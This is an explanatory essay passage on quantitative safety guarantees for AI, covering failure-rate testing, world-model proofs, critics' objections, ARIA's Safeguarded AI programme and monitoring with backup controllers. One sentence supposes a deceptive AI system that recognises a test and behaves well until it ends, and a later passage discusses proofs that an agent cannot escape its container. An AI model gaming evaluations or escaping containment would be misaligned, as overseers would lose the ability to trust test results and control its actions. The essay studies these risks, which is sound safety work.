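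Aviation engineers get around this partly by measuring how often individual hardware parts fail and combining the rates. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same reasoning for AI. If two obstacle detectors each miss an obstacle once in 30,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it about once in a billion. But if the developer trained both on the same photographs, they may miss the same obstacles, and the true rate could be close to one in 30,000.

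Aviation regulators require a more rigorous development process for software whose faults would be more dangerous, but they don't ask for a measured software failure rate. The precedent therefore supports a numerical target for a whole aircraft more than one for the AI system inside it.

Readers can also infer too much from a small test. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is three in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the rate is probably below one in a million, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. They add that the result may not last, since other people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them.

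AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because they can act quickly and in many copies. A developer running 100 million simulated actions a day would reach three billion in a month. But this would establish a failure rate only for the simulated situations. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Evidence can refute a very small bound much faster than it can confirm one. If the failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour, the chance of any failure in the first 10,000 hours is at most one in 100,000, so a single early accident would almost certainly discredit the bound. Privacy audits have the same asymmetry. But an auditor can attack a test model without hurting anyone, whereas society can't wait for an AI catastrophe to find out that a bound was wrong.

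A proof is attractive because it doesn't depend on observing rare failures. But readers then have to judge how far to trust the world model rather than how often the system fails, and there may also be little data on the rarest events to test that model against.

### What critics and proponents disagree about

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson extensively. He argues that proofs apply to simplified descriptions of the world, not to the world itself. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers verified the onboard software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

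The essay replies that a simplified description can be safe to rely on if it is conservative. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature or having complete data about the starting conditions. The essay also cites a table tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot became good enough to beat most people.

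The robot shows that rough models can be very useful, although according to the essay, its model had no certified error bound. The robot can tolerate a badly predicted bounce because it only loses a point, but a safety proof requires showing that the approximation never errs in the dangerous direction.

Dickson also objects that proponents promise failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now a technical lead on ARIA's programme, answered that the approach doesn't rely on a rate of zero, since the specification can itself contain probabilities. This is a fair description of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. Allowing probabilities makes the proposal more credible, but it also makes the guarantee harder to interpret. Readers told that a system will never do something need to know what "something" means. If they are told instead that the probability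 is one in ten thousand, they also need to know over what period and have a way to judge whether that is low enough.

Another dispute is over Dickson's expectation that any guarantees will cover only short periods. The essay accepts that this may often be true, but argues that short guarantees can be enough if a simpler backup controller is available. The proof then only has to show that, over the next few steps, the backup could still return the system to safety. This would suit a vehicle that can brake, but not a chatbot that has just explained how to make a weapon, because no backup can undo the disclosure.

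The essay recommends monitoring the system after deployment and switching to the backup if events depart from the world model. The example with a 1% chance of a wrong model shows why a monitor is useful even alongside a bound. The bound applies only inside the model, and the monitor checks for errors in the model. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore goes too far when it says monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had ...". But the comment does identify a problem with how developers might advertise a bound. If they need a monitor because the model may be wrong, they shouldn't present the model's figure as the probability of harm in the real world.

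The critics' case is strongest for systems that talk to people. In another comment on the same essay, a reader asked how anyone could produce a cautious but sound model of human psychology. To be sure to cover every possible reaction, a model might have to allow that any sentence could persuade somebody to do anything, and then no chatbot would pass verification. Narrowing the model would let some chatbots pass but require a proof about how people respond to language. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a robust specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

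Biology has similar difficulties. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that screens DNA orders and checks that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the biology needed for such proposals would take "like a thousand years of progress". He likes the idea of using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

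Proponents such as Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a system can carry out a harmful plan by predicting the consequences of that plan alone, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might follow. Predicting the consequences of one plan may be possible long before such a proof is.

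They have a stronger case when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A company that releases a chatbot after testing it assumes that its users will behave roughly like its testers. The company may never write this assumption down, in which case outsiders can't challenge it. Anyone who builds a world model at least has to state their assumptions precisely enough for a program to use them.

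### Where the work stands in late 2026

ARIA's plans have moved away from bounding the harm done by general AI systems. The original programme had £59 million to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another operate only after proving a limit on the probability of harm. Likely first uses included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped a competition that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning for this. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems but allowed the first to finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug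 industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, and focuses on making society more resilient. The programme, due to end in late 2027, is building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

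ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also inviting more teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs, according to the programme's funding page. Teams must state which attacks and assumptions each proof covers, and a separate team will try to break the result.

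These projects may be valuable for AI safety. For instance, a proof that an agent can't escape its software container would limit what the agent could do, whatever its goals. But such a proof is about the container, so it is closer to the proofs for the verified libraries described earlier than to a claim about the probability that an AI system harms anyone. It also doesn't cover what the agent can do through its permitted outputs.

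More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities for AI safety. Their report, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". It describes quantitative risk assessment methods, which would reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins, as an important open area of research.

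The report also separates verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) from validation (checking whether the specification meets people's needs). A developer could prove a bound on harm and still fail at validation because the definition of harm was too narrow. Song and colleagues use "assurance" for the whole process, including specification, validation, design, implementation and verification, so even a perfect proof provides only part of the assurance that a system is safe.

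### Is a probability of harm easier to interpret than epsilon?

A limit on the probability of killing someone is easier to interpret than epsilon or a certified radius in one important way. Most people can tell that "a one in ten thousand chance of killing someone this year" is about deaths, and that one in a million would be better. Epsilon limits a ratio of probabilities, and a certified radius limits a distance between lists of numbers. A regulator could also compare a yearly probability of death with the risks of flying or driving, but has no epsilon values from familiar activities to use for comparison.

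The advantage shrinks when the definition of harm is technical. If the specification fills hundreds of pages of logic, an ordinary reader cannot tell what outcome "a one in ten thousand chance of violating the specification" refers to. Participants in the experiments on temporal logic often approved short specifications that allowed their team to lose a simple game. A definition of harm for a general-purpose system would be much longer and have far more gaps for readers to miss.

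Dalrymple and colleagues think explicit specifications would help democratic oversight, because regulators and the public could examine them and object. But they would need help finding what a specification leaves out. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the writing of proofs, trust depends more on specifications and assumptions, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". The programme therefore includes tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected could decide together which risks to accept, whereas data subjects have rarely had a say in choosing epsilon.

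A harm bound is probably harder to check than epsilon, which experts can audit or recalculate from the source code. A proof checker can confirm that the bound holds within a world model, but no comparable program can confirm that the model is accurate. Outsiders would have to judge claims about physics, economics and human behaviour as well as the mathematics.

Developers would also have an incentive to report a low number. Companies can reduce a reported epsilon by protecting a smaller unit of data. A developer could similarly lower a harm bound without making the AI system any safer by quoting the risk per action instead of per year, counting deaths but not injuries, leaving malicious users out of the world model, or raising α enough to exclude pessimistic theories. No developer is known to have done this, but hardly any harm bounds exist yet. The incentive would be stronger if developers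 had to report a low number before they could sell a product.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. The comparison supports requiring evidence before release, but drug companies can measure side effects in thousands of patients, while no trial could measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Such a law would have to set the highest acceptable probability of harm, define which harms count and over what period, and name someone independent to examine the world model.
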